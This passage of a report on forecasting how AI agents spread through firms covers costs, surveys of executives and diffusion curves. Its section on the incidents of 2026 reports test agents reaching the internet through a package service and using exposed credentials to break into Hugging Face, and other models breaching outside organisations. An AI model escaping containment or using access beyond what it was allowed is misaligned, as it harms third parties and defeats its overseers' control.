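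Businesses outside OpenAI are also moving to larger models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold. Those models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold. A spending forecast based only on one model's price would miss this shift.

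Token costs matter most when success is rare. In the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 per cent of projects on a budget of $50 each. If it spent the whole budget each time, each accepted project cost about $600 in tokens, the same as the average price freelancers received. That excludes the time spent rejecting about eleven failed attempts for every success.

Spending more on open-ended work also brings diminishing gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is the better deal, and above it the person is. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 improving a method that volunteers had already refined many times.

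People needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, with gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and a contest with easier gains left would probably have favoured the agents more. Still, a firm that gives an agent open-ended work needs to decide when to stop paying for tokens and hand the problem to a person.

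A cap on token spending also changes which tasks are worth delegating. Without a cap, a firm should delegate every task that saves money, but under a cap it should start with the tasks that save the most per dollar of tokens. The sales report saves about $14 per dollar ($142 ÷ $10). A larger job that uses $500 of tokens and saves $1,000 has a bigger total saving but saves only $2 per dollar, so a tight cap would exclude it first. Caps therefore tend to hold back long, autonomous tasks more than short ones.

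OpenAI's researchers seem to think agents are worth far more than their price. When they were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, their median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. People tend to overstate such hypothetical sacrifices, and few firms do work that suits agents as well as OpenAI's does.

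### Which cost matters most

The sales report can show which part of the calculation has the most influence. In the table, one part changes at a time while the others stay the same.

| Part that changes | Starting value | Agent's cost if it doubles | Value at which delegation stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that fail the check | 20% | $146 | 79% |
| Checking time | 30 minutes | $128 | 2 hours 52 minutes |
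| Tokens | $10 | $108 | $152 |
| Chance of an uncaught error | 1% | $108 | 15.2% |
| Damage from an uncaught error | $1,000 | $108 | $15,200 |

For this kind of task, reliability affects the saving most, followed by checking time. Redoing and checking make up $78 of the $98. Free tokens would lower the agent's cost to $88, while passing the check 95 per cent of the time would lower it to $62. Checking would then make up almost half of the total, so further gains in reliability would save little unless people also found faster ways to check.

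The damage an error can do varies more than reliability or checking time. Reliability can't rise above 100 per cent, and few checks take longer than the task itself, but an error may cost nothing in a draft that nobody uses and millions of dollars in a construction plan. Whether a firm delegates a task at all therefore depends mostly on the possible damage, while reliability and checking time determine how much it saves. Better models will lead firms to adopt agents quickly for low-stakes work, but will have much less effect where one mistake can cost more than years of savings.

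Price has the least influence in the example, but it would matter more to a firm with lower wages. For someone paid $15 an hour, the report costs $60 to write by hand and $39.50 with an agent. If the agent used $50 of tokens, delegation would cost $79.50, more than writing it by hand, whereas the $60-an-hour analyst would still save $102. Providers charge for tokens by use, not by local wages, so price can limit the use of agents in poorer countries long after it has stopped mattering in richer ones.

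Reliability also affects how much autonomy people grant agents. Suppose the analyst could skip the check, and every error that got through cost the same amount. With an 80 per cent pass rate, 21 reports in 100 would then contain an error, including one she would have missed even if she had checked. Skipping the check would be cheaper whenever an error cost less than $390. At a 95 per cent pass rate, that limit rises to $840. As agents improve, it therefore makes sense to leave a wider range of work unchecked, even if nobody's attitude to AI has changed. But people may decide to stop checking because of a success rate that leaves out the errors they never noticed.

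## Assessing what speeds and slows adoption inside organisations

The monthly sales report costs $240 when the analyst writes it and $98 when an agent does, so delegating it would save her firm $142 a report. But before the agent can write its first report, someone has to connect it to the sales records, decide which files it may open, take it through a security review and teach the analyst to check its work. Suppose this set-up costs $12,000. Delegating one analyst's twelve reports saves $1,704 a year, so the firm would take about seven years to recover the money. If 20 analysts write similar reports and share the set-up, the firm saves $34,080 a year and recovers the money in about four months.

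Large firms can spread the set-up cost over more work, which is probably one reason AI use rises with firm size in the Census data. Many firms also want a quick return. An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte, a consultancy, that projects there had to show value within three to six months. Of the two analyst projects, only the one with 20 analysts would meet that requirement.

The person who decides may also have more to lose than to gain. A head of sales who approves the agent takes the blame if a wrong total reaches a customer, while the hours saved may appear in someone else's budget. She can sensibly refuse to give the agent a task even if doing so would benefit the firm as a whole.

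### Deloitte's survey of 501 leaders

Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) and a longer report give the most detailed recent account of these obstacles. Both are based on a survey between April and June 2026 of 501 senior managers and executives at American organisations who worked on their organisation's agent strategy or its implementation. Of their organisations, 42 per cent were testing agents or had a few in use, 43 per cent were expanding them across functions, and 15 per cent had many agents working together at scale.

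Deloitte included only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the 15 per cent is not a share of all firms. The highest estimate from the surveys of small firms is that about 16 per cent of American firms have some contact with agents. Fifteen per cent of those is between 2 and 3 per cent of all American firms. Even that is probably too high, because organisations with a senior manager for agent strategy are likely to be larger than most.

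Three obstacles to adoption stood out. Seventy-two per cent of leaders said they lacked unified, accessible data, 70 per cent said they couldn't trust and govern agents, and 67 per cent said integration was too costly and complex. Deloitte also asked how prepared the organisations were. Fifty-two per cent felt ready in strategy, 48 per cent in technology infrastructure, 42 per cent in data and 39 per cent in risk and governance, but only 25 per cent in workforce and 21 per cent in business processes.

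Since 72 per cent said they lack usable data and 42 per cent said their data foundation is ready, at least 14 per cent gave both answers. Some leaders evidently see data as a problem but not a serious one, so the 72 per cent figure overstates how many organisations the problem actually stops.

Deloitte's respondents expect little redesign of work by mid-2028 and a great deal by mid-2030:

| Share of leaders who expect | Within two years | Within four years |
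|---|---|---|
| At least half of processes redesigned around agents | 31% | 74% |
| Agents that coordinate across functions | 25% | 58% |
| Blurred boundaries between functions | 35% | 67% |

Only one in five leaders said their organisation was prepared to redesign processes to run autonomously. Most of those Deloitte interviewed were instead "layering", or adding agents to existing processes. Layering pays back sooner, while redesign can take years. Even among organisations with agents at scale, only 46 per cent said their processes were ready, though that group has only about 75 members, so the margin of error is eleven points either way.

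### What surveys by sellers of advice can show

Deloitte concludes that firms must redesign how they work, and it sells help with doing so. The history of electric power suggests that the advice is sound, but a forecaster should still check how companies like Deloitte choose their survey respondents and word their conclusions.

Like McKinsey's survey, those by the consultancy Deloitte and the research firm Forrester tend to reach keen adopters. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed 3,235 leaders in 2025 at organisations it described as "on the leading edge of AI". Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* (2025) acknowledges that its sample leaned towards advanced adopters.

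The results can differ as sharply as the counts of AI users did. HFS Research's *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (2026) surveyed very large companies in partnership with Infosys, which sells IT services. SnapLogic, whose software connects agents to a firm's data, published *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026).

| | Deloitte | HFS Research | SnapLogic |
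|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 501 US leaders at organisations at least piloting agents | 505 decision-makers at Global 2000 companies | 1,000 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Germany |
| Scale | 15% have agents at scale | 20% are in the two most advanced of four stages | 85% have agents at scale or are fully prepared for it |
| Data | 72% lack unified, accessible data | 44% name data and infrastructure among the biggest barriers | 77% say agents have, or would have, full or extensive access to what they need |

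SnapLogic's figures are so high partly because they combine what firms do with what firms think they could do. Its respondents also run the IT systems in question, so they were partly assessing their own work.

A survey's text can also go beyond its data. HFS Research writes that more than half of companies acknowledge a need for major redesign of their cybersecurity. Its own chart is the better source, and there 23 per cent say they need significant upgrades, 61 per cent say they could extend or adapt what they have, and 16 per cent say they are ready now.

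Executives forecast some things more reliably than others. Firms in the Census survey predicted their own AI use six months ahead quite accurately. Predictions of reorganisation have been less accurate. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents who had expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who now report that it did. HFS Research found that 28 per cent had seen no measurable value from agents so far, while nobody expected to still see none in one to two years. Deloitte's 74 per cent for 2030 is therefore better read as an ambition, which many of those organisations will probably miss.

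These surveys are most useful for ranking obstacles and for following one question over time. Deloitte and HFS Research both rank data as the top obstacle, though they used different questions and samples. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share of organisations that had deployed agents barely changed (55 and 53 per cent), but the share that coordinated several agents across workflows doubled from 9 to 18 per cent. In those months, agents spread mostly within organisations that already had them.

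### Limits inside the organisation

Scattered data can slow adoption. A company may list the same customer as "Miller Ltd" in its sales system and "J. Miller" in its billing system. An experienced clerk knows they are one customer, but an agent may send two reminders. Only 16 per cent of the companies in the HFS Research survey had data available in real time, and 64 per cent needed at least moderate set-up work to connect agents to their systems.

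Most permission systems are designed for people, who are expected to know when to use their access. Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026) quotes Ali Sarrafi, head of the software company Kovant, on an agent that may look up travellers' preferences. When it books a trip for one employee, it should see only that employee's data, but an ordinary permission gives it access to everyone's. A firm can restrict access task by task, but it first has to know which data is sensitive. Only about half of the 3,934 leaders in a PwC survey had classified their data, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026). HFS Research found that 12 per cent of respondents were comfortable with giving agents broad access to sensitive data, while 53 per cent allowed it only under clear rules for particular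 uses.

Unwritten knowledge can slow the adoption of agents. An analyst may know that one region always reports its sales a week late and allow for the gap, but unless someone writes that down, an agent will report a slump. Executives whom Deloitte interviewed named poorly documented processes as an obstacle. One energy company had already documented many of its finance processes for an earlier wave of automation and could use those records to plan its agents. Past automation therefore helps predict which firms will move quickly.

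**Responsibility.** A firm can't pass the blame for a mistake to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Firms also have to decide who inside the company answers for an agent. KPMG found that 34 per cent gave accountability for AI decisions to a named senior executive, 32 per cent to the chief executive or executive committee, and 14 per cent to the head of a business unit. In the HFS Research survey, 28 per cent reported fragmented or competing responsibilities and 20 per cent were still debating them. Dedicated cross-functional teams were in place at 83 per cent of the most advanced companies, a group of only about 30.

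**The cost of auditing.** A regulated firm may also have to prove what its agents did. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) calls the cost of this the "trust tax". The firm must log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor, which Forrester considers too expensive currently. Forrester gives no figure, so a forecaster has to estimate one. If a compliance officer who costs $60 an hour needs an hour and a half to review the record behind each sales report, the saving falls from $142 to $52 a report, and the 20 analysts' project takes almost a year to pay back instead of four months.

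The cost of auditing may partly explain why 70 per cent of Deloitte's respondents can't trust and govern agents, but Deloitte asks about confidence, whereas Forrester asks about expense. Better logging tools would lower the expense without persuading a manager who thinks the agent is unreliable. Many firms don't do this auditing at all. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026) reports that most enterprises can't verify what their agents do, though more than a third already have agents in finance and accounting. The cost of auditing hasn't kept those firms from deploying agents, but they could face it all at once if an auditor or regulator asks for the records. It is cheaper to check results rather than each step, which 52 per cent of KPMG's respondents planned as their main safeguard.

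**Sector rules.** Only 18 per cent of companies in the HFS Research survey named regulation or law as one of their biggest barriers. Among the most advanced companies, it ranked second, behind cybersecurity. Firms that use agents for summaries and support tickets may not have run into the rules yet, so regulation may matter more to them later. Rules also affect which tasks come first. In healthcare and life sciences, the most common use was monitoring and reporting on operations, at 31 per cent. In insurance, Forrester (2026) advises firms to stop pursuing autonomous agents and work on trust. An executive at the security company Thales said in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) that some customers don't deploy agents where security standards are still unsettled.

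HFS Research reports that 52 per cent of organisations face staff resistance to agents, according to decision-makers describing their employees. In 30 per cent of organisations staff are sceptical, and in 22 per cent they actively avoid or oppose agents. Fear of being replaced was the most common concern, at 56 per cent. Training might reduce the scepticism, but 40 per cent named a lack of training as a problem. Training is unlikely to help much with the fear, which may be justified.

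Deloitte's three main obstacles do not include doubts about whether agents are worth having. Ensono (2026), an IT services company that distributes Forrester's report, quotes the report as calling proof of value the primary barrier to scale. In SnapLogic's survey, 54 per cent had abandoned AI projects because their value was unclear. SnapLogic's title describes these projects as agentic, but the finding mentions only AI projects. Some of them may have deserved to fail, so a forecaster who attributes every abandoned project to organisational friction may overestimate how much adoption will grow once that friction eases.

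### What pushes organisations to adopt

Competition creates urgency, but companies cite other reasons for adopting agents more often. When HFS Research asked for the top reasons for pursuing agents, 25 per cent said that competitors were deploying them, while 47 per cent cited the need to rethink the business model and 40 per cent cited customers who expected faster service. The two more common answers may also reflect some fear of competitors. A head of product at a life sciences company told Deloitte that without agents the company might be irrelevant in five or ten years. A project may have to pay back within six months, so competition probably explains decisions to start using agents better than decisions to redesign work around them.

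Mandates from management work faster. Thirty-seven per cent of the companies in the HFS Research survey were pursuing agents because their executives wanted clear, measurable progress on AI. Half of SnapLogic's respondents felt pressure to keep investing in agents even when the value was hard to prove. A mandate can raise use within weeks, as it did in OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams. But it raises whatever executives measure, so if they count employees with an agent, adoption will rise quickly and intensity of use may not. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, the share of workers with approved AI tools rose from under four in ten to about six in ten within a year, while a smaller share used them in everyday work.

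Vendors now also send "forward deployed engineers" to do the adapting. They work inside the customer's organisation and connect the product to its systems. In May 2026, according to Forrester, Anthropic announced a separate company for such services, backed by investors including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs. The engineers relieve a customer's shortage of skills and carry lessons from one customer to the next, as architects and engineers did in the spread of electric drive. Their number is limited, so vendors will presumably send them to large customers first, which would widen the gap between large and small firms.

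Governments also set adoption targets. China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, which aims for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These figures are not forecasts of agent use, and sales of new phones could meet much of the target because it groups agents with devices such as phones. Officials responsible for meeting a target also have reason to count generously. The plan may still lead state-owned firms and public bodies to adopt agents earlier than costs alone would, so forecasts for China should allow for some effect on adoption, but a much smaller one on how intensively agents are used.

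### Whether agents can do the integration themselves

Agents are best at software, and much of integration is software work. If agents can write the connectors and clean the records, they might quickly remove the obstacles Deloitte lists, without any reorganisation.

This argument is strongest on cost. Five analysts who together write 60 reports a year save $8,520 a year. A project that costs $12,000 to set up takes 17 months to pay back, but if agents cut that cost to $3,000, it takes about four. Many mid-sized projects that now fail a six-month payback test would then pass it. Agents that operate a computer through its screen could avoid some connectors. New firms can also build their systems around agents from the start, as new factories did with unit drive.

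The time saved is smaller than the money saved, because integration is only one stage. Suppose an insurer wants agents to settle simple claims. Connecting them to its systems takes five months, the security review two, legal approval three, and training and a trial run four. Done one after another, these stages take 14 months. If agents cut the connecting work to one month, the total falls to ten. A well-run insurer would seek legal approval while the engineers work, which cuts the original total to 11 months. Faster connecting then saves only two months, because legal approval still takes three.

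An agent can't do this work without access, either. To reconcile two customer databases, it has to read both and change at least one, and only 12 per cent of companies in the HFS Research survey are comfortable with such broad access. It can list the records that don't match, but someone has to decide whose version to use. It also can't accept legal responsibility or persuade staff that their jobs are safe.

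In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI outcomes depend on the art of unlearning* (2026), an executive at the AI services company Tenarai describes moving a logistics firm's data to the cloud. The engineering was complex, but changing the habits of long-serving analysts was harder. He sells that kind of help, so his account alone is weak evidence, but HFS Research's ranking of barriers is consistent with it. Data and infrastructure is the top barrier at every stage except the most advanced, where cybersecurity and regulation overtake it. Agents will probably shorten the technical stage and leave firms waiting for approvals and for people to adapt.

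### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 explains in ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (2026) that they reached the internet through a package service inside their test environment, then used 14 Hugging Face credentials they found exposed online. METR, which investigated, reported that the break-in happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests.

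Both cases arose in developers' tests of hacking ability, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent that files invoices will misbehave. They provide more evidence about containment, since a firm that relies on a restriction nobody has tried to break may have the same weakness as the testers.

Failures in ordinary use are less dramatic but much more common. Plumb's *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (2026) reports an August survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61 per cent said that in the previous year an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026) describes research for a security vendor that found firms struggling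 to detect and contain agents acting outside their permitted scope.

VentureBeat's survey is also the best evidence that firms became more cautious. In July, 75 per cent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, that share fell to 56 per cent, while the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

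The timing is consistent with a reaction to Hugging Face, but the survey can't establish that it was one. VentureBeat questioned different readers each month, and only about 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Plumb notes that the fall also appears among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88 to 61 per cent, so a change in the proportion of decision-makers doesn't explain it. The samples probably differed in other ways, because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month, and so many organisations are unlikely to have adopted them in a few weeks. The 56 per cent also includes 24 per cent who only have plans, so firms may have shelved plans without withdrawing any permission already in force.

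Other evidence points to little change in whether firms deploy agents. SnapLogic began its survey on 21 July, days after the break-in became public, and 90 per cent of respondents trusted, or would trust, agents' work. PwC found that fewer than a quarter of leaders would let agents contain and fix cyberattacks without approval, but it began its survey in May, so much of that caution predates the incident. Cost had already slowed some firms. PPC Land (2026) reports a KPMG finding that 24 per cent of organisations had scaled back an agent deployment and 25 per cent had delayed one because expected costs began to outweigh the value. The laboratories' pauses in training affected future models more than the agents customers already had. On present evidence, the incidents justify somewhat lower forecasts of autonomy but no change to forecasts of adoption.

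### Assessing a particular firm or sector

An assessment should start with a function, because agents spread unevenly within the same company. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) gives the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations were scaling agents as 12 per cent in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management and 3 per cent in manufacturing. The next step is to ask about each limit in a way that a confident executive can't answer with a simple yes:

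| Limit | Evidence to ask for | What shortens the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How many systems the task touches, and who corrects them when they disagree | Agents that write connectors, a single owner for the records |
| Access | Whether permissions apply to a task or to a whole account | Data classification, temporary credentials |
| Unwritten knowledge | Whether a new employee could do the task from the manual | Records from earlier automation |
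| Responsibility | The name of the person who answers for an error | A central team with authority to decide |
| Rules | Which actions an auditor must be able to trace | Automatic logs, checks on results |
| Staff | Whether people use the agent when nobody requires it | Time to practise, credible promises about jobs |

Organisations that are ready in one of these areas tend to be ready in the others, so multiplying the limits as if they were independent gives misleading results. In Deloitte's survey, 42 per cent of organisations were ready in data, 39 per cent in governance, 25 per cent in workforce and 21 per cent in processes. Multiplying these shares gives less than 1 per cent ready in all four, yet 15 per cent had agents at scale. Some organisations also scale agents in simple work without being ready in every area.

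Forecasters do better to estimate how long each stage of adoption will take and find the one that delays the rest. An IT help desk has written procedures and a log of every request, and a wrong answer usually leads only to a second call. Its slowest stage is probably connecting the agent to its systems. Agents can speed up that work, so forecasts of help desk adoption should rise as models improve. A health insurer's claims department may have equally good records, but it also has to explain each refusal to patients and regulators. A better model won't shorten that stage much, so a forecaster should watch for rule changes or for a competitor whose agents have already passed an audit.

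## Projecting how fast agents will spread

Estimating each stage of adoption works for one firm or sector. For a whole economy, forecasters usually fit a curve to the share of firms that have adopted agents so far and extend it. This takes very little data, so forecasters can do it easily and may trust the result too much.

### The logistic curve

A logistic curve has three parameters. The ceiling is the highest share that adoption will ever reach, the midpoint is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and the speed sets how steep the curve is. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models the spread of AI with this equation:

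share at time t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (t − midpoint)))

Adoption takes almost nine years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling at a speed of 0.5 a year, and about four and a half years at a speed of 1.

Economists use the curve largely because of Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. He fitted a separate curve to each region. Farmers in Iowa went from 10 to 90 per cent hybrid seed in about four years, a speed of about 1.1 a year, while parts of the South started later and moved more slowly. Griliches attributed most of the differences in speed and ceiling to how much extra profit hybrids brought, and the late starts to the seed companies, which had to breed new hybrids for each region and entered the most promising markets first. Agents could spread in a similar way if developers have to train them separately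 for each kind of work.

In a logistic curve, all adoption comes from imitation, because a non-adopter's chance of adopting is proportional to the share that has already adopted. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt regardless of what others do. In his model, a non-adopter's chance of adopting in a given year is p + q × (share that has already adopted), where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. When p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve.

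There is some evidence that firms imitate each other in adopting AI. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study in which researchers told euro-area firms how much their competitors had invested in AI. The firms then raised their forecast of future adoption by roughly 4 percentage points and their own planned investment by nearly 2 points, though they may not carry out these plans. Larger firms tended to underestimate adoption more than smaller ones, so news about rivals may surprise them more.

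### Fitting the curve to the Census figures

Anyone can fit a logistic curve to the Census Bureau's series by hand. The logarithm of share ÷ (ceiling − share) rises by the same amount each year, and that amount is the speed. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the steps are:

1. In November 2025, 17.3 per cent of firms used AI. 17.3 ÷ 82.7 = 0.209, and the natural logarithm of that is −1.564.
2. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent did. 24.6 ÷ 75.4 = 0.326, with a logarithm of −1.120.
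3. The two surveys are 46 weeks apart, or 0.88 years. The speed is therefore 0.444 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.50 a year.
4. At the midpoint the logarithm is zero. It still has 1.120 to climb, which takes about 2.2 years, so half of firms would use AI around the end of 2028.

Other ceilings give different results from the same two readings:

| Ceiling | Speed per year | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 | Half of all firms |
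|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 35% | 47% | 71% | End of 2028 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 34% | 42% | 53% | End of 2029 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 31% | 36% | 39% | Never |

Answers to the Bureau's earlier, narrower question give the same speed, 0.50 a year, if the ceiling is 100 per cent. According to EIG, an American research group, use of AI in producing goods or services rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. The change in wording therefore raised the level of reported use without obviously changing the speed.

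The date of the midpoint is much less certain. If the first reading was one point too low and the last was one point too high, half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2029 instead of 2028. If both errors were reversed, they would reach that share by mid-2028. Errors of this size are plausible, since the series once fell 1.4 points within weeks.

Growth also wasn't steady over the period. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, so at least 4.6 of the 7.3 points came in the last five months. A curve through only those months gives a speed of at least 0.63 and a midpoint no later than mid-2028. The two surveys after October's change of wording found 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, slightly below the 25.0 and 25.3 predicted by the original curve. The gap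 is too small, and covers too short a time, to count against that curve.

The date when half of firms use AI also depends on how much adoption comes from imitation. If 2 per cent of the firms without AI adopt it independently each year and the rest of the growth is imitation, the date is around March 2029, only about three months later than with the logistic curve. If nobody imitates and about 10.5 per cent of the firms without AI adopt it each year, the date moves to autumn 2030.

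For some purposes, such as forecasting effects on jobs, half of all firms is the wrong target. Firms with 250 or more staff employ more than half of American workers, and if adoption among them keeps rising at the speed of Willison's averages since February 2026, it will pass 50% in the first half of 2027. The halfway point for jobs should therefore come well before 2028.

### Why early data can't settle the ceiling

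On a logistic curve, the share of adopters grows at a yearly rate of speed × (1 − share ÷ ceiling). Over these 46 weeks, the share of firms using AI grew at about 40 per cent a year, at an average level of 21 per cent. Both a speed of 0.50 with a ceiling of 100 per cent and a speed of 0.84 with a ceiling of 40 per cent give that growth. In the middle of the period, the curves with the highest and lowest ceilings are less than a third of a point apart, too close to distinguish with a survey whose results swing by a point or more. Even by October 2027, the gap is only about four points.

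The ceiling on adoption becomes visible only when growth slows, usually after the midpoint, and even then a pause can look like the ceiling. AI use at large companies dipped in 2025, which Gizmodo reported as a decline, but a year later it was rising quickly. A forecast that took the dip for the ceiling would have set it at about 14 per cent.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the spread of older technologies. In 2025, according to Kommersant, 54.6 per cent of firms across the OECD used cloud computing, almost twenty years after Amazon began selling it, and 37.7 per cent used big-data analysis. These figures make a ceiling of 60 or even 40 per cent believable for the next decade, though both technologies may still be spreading. Cloud computing also doesn't improve in the way AI models do. If agents become cheaper and more reliable, firms with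 no use for them today may find one, which would raise the ceiling.

Chen uses two assumptions to estimate a ceiling on the share of tasks AI will do. If AI can eventually do 60 per cent of tasks and firms automate 80 per cent of those, AI will do 48 per cent of all tasks. Chen presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast. The 48 per cent is a share of tasks, not firms, so every firm could use AI even if AI did only about half of their tasks.

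### A separate curve for agents

A curve for AI use of any kind doesn't describe the spread of agents, still less of agents that work unsupervised. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 47 per cent of respondents were scaling chatbots and about two in ten were scaling agents, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026). The share at large organisations rose from 27 to 40 per cent over the past year, a speed of 0.59. The share at smaller organisations didn't change, so their speed was zero and their projected curve never reaches half.

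Earlier estimates put the share of American firms that use agents at about 4 to 6 per cent. Starting from 5 per cent in October 2026, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the date when half of firms use agents depends almost entirely on the assumed speed:

| Agents spread as fast as | Speed per year | Share in October 2027 | Half of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1.1 | 14% | Mid-2029 |
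| AI of any kind in American firms | 0.50 | 8% | Second half of 2032 |
| Electric motors in American factories | 0.12 | 6% | About 2051 |

A representative survey of agent use in autumn 2027 could rule out one end of this range, because the gap between 6 and 14 per cent is much larger than the usual swings. But such a survey may not exist, because the Census Bureau's regular question doesn't cover agents separately.

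The autonomy firms give agents may not follow an S-curve, which only rises, because firms can quickly withdraw permissions. VentureBeat's surveys suggest that firms' willingness to skip human review fell within a single month of 2026. Forecasting a range for autonomy is therefore safer than extending a curve.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

How fast earlier technologies spread suggests how fast agents could plausibly spread. The table measures time from when ordinary customers could first buy each technology. The household figures come from Census Bureau surveys, and the AI figures come from Gallup polls summarised in 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). The last column assumes a ceiling of 100 per cent throughout.

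| Technology | Clock starts | Reaches half | Years | Speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, as a share of power capacity in American factories | 1882, Edison's first power station in New York | 1919 | 37 | 0.12 |
| Computers in American homes | 1981, IBM's personal computer | 2000 | 19 | 0.15 |
| Internet in American homes | 1995, opening to commercial use | 2001 | 6 | 0.38 |
| AI used at work by American employees | 2022, ChatGPT | 2026 | 3.5 | About 0.5 |

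The speed of adoption is calculated from two later readings, so it depends less on the chosen start date than the number of years does. The internet went from 18 per cent of homes in 1997 to 50 per cent in 2001, and AI went from 21 per cent of employees in 2023 to 52 per cent in May 2026. By this measure AI is spreading somewhat faster than the internet did and three to four times as fast as home computers did.

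Much of that lead comes from what the figures count. A family that bought a computer in the 1980s paid a large part of a month's income for it, whereas an employee counts as an AI user after typing questions into a free chatbot, using a computer and internet connection she already has. The motor figures count a share of all the power in use, and AI would score far lower on a similar measure, such as its share of working hours. The starting date also makes AI's spread look faster, because developers had sold access to language models for some time before ChatGPT made them popular.

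Other features of the table make AI look slower than it is. The internet's start date leaves out a quarter of a century of use by universities and the military, during which engineers worked out how to run it. Half of American homes got electricity only after utilities had built lines to them, and software doesn't have to wait for that. Home computers and internet connections changed gradually, whereas employees who learned to use a chatbot in 2023 now face a different product. The start date for agents is arguably 2025, and nobody has enough data yet to calculate how fast they are spreading.

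### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the reasoning from their original essay. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so they depend on the slow stages that follow invention. The guide divides diffusion into people learning to use a product and organisations and laws changing around it. The second part is harder to predict because it often needs many parties to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

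So the strength of any new model shouldn't affect their case. They were puzzled when interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, because their forecast never depended on capability stalling. They see developers' turn towards products as better evidence for their view. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests to them that developers no longer expect a more capable model to remove the obstacles by itself.

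One of their examples can support a forecast of either slow or fast adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone used them. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose automatically when to think. The slow start is what they would expect, but when the obstacle is an awkward product, a design change can end the wait in weeks. Their forecast that adoption will take decades rests on laws, liability and reorganisation, which no product release can change so quickly.

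The best-known rebuttals accept that AI's effects may start slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published response, argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, since impacts may be gradual only at first. The S-curve supports this objection because every logistic curve is nearly flat at the beginning. Slow early spread is therefore weak evidence of how fast agents will spread later.

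Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts more weight on AI that improves itself. He argues that if AI systems can do the research that produces better systems, capability could rise so fast that the history of earlier technologies is no guide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology, so better AI design can't remove them. Hospitals would still need to run trials, and regulators would still need to approve the results.

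The reply is convincing for work where the outside limits are legal or physical. It is weaker for freelance design or software, where a customer can switch to an agent tomorrow without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also hard to test. They call their thesis almost tautological and decline to describe 2035 or 2045, though they do expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They are, however, developing their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into a system that detects when agents become capable enough to have major effects in a field, which offers another kind of test. If agents reach that point and little changes for years, Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support.

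### The case that capable agents would spread like new staff

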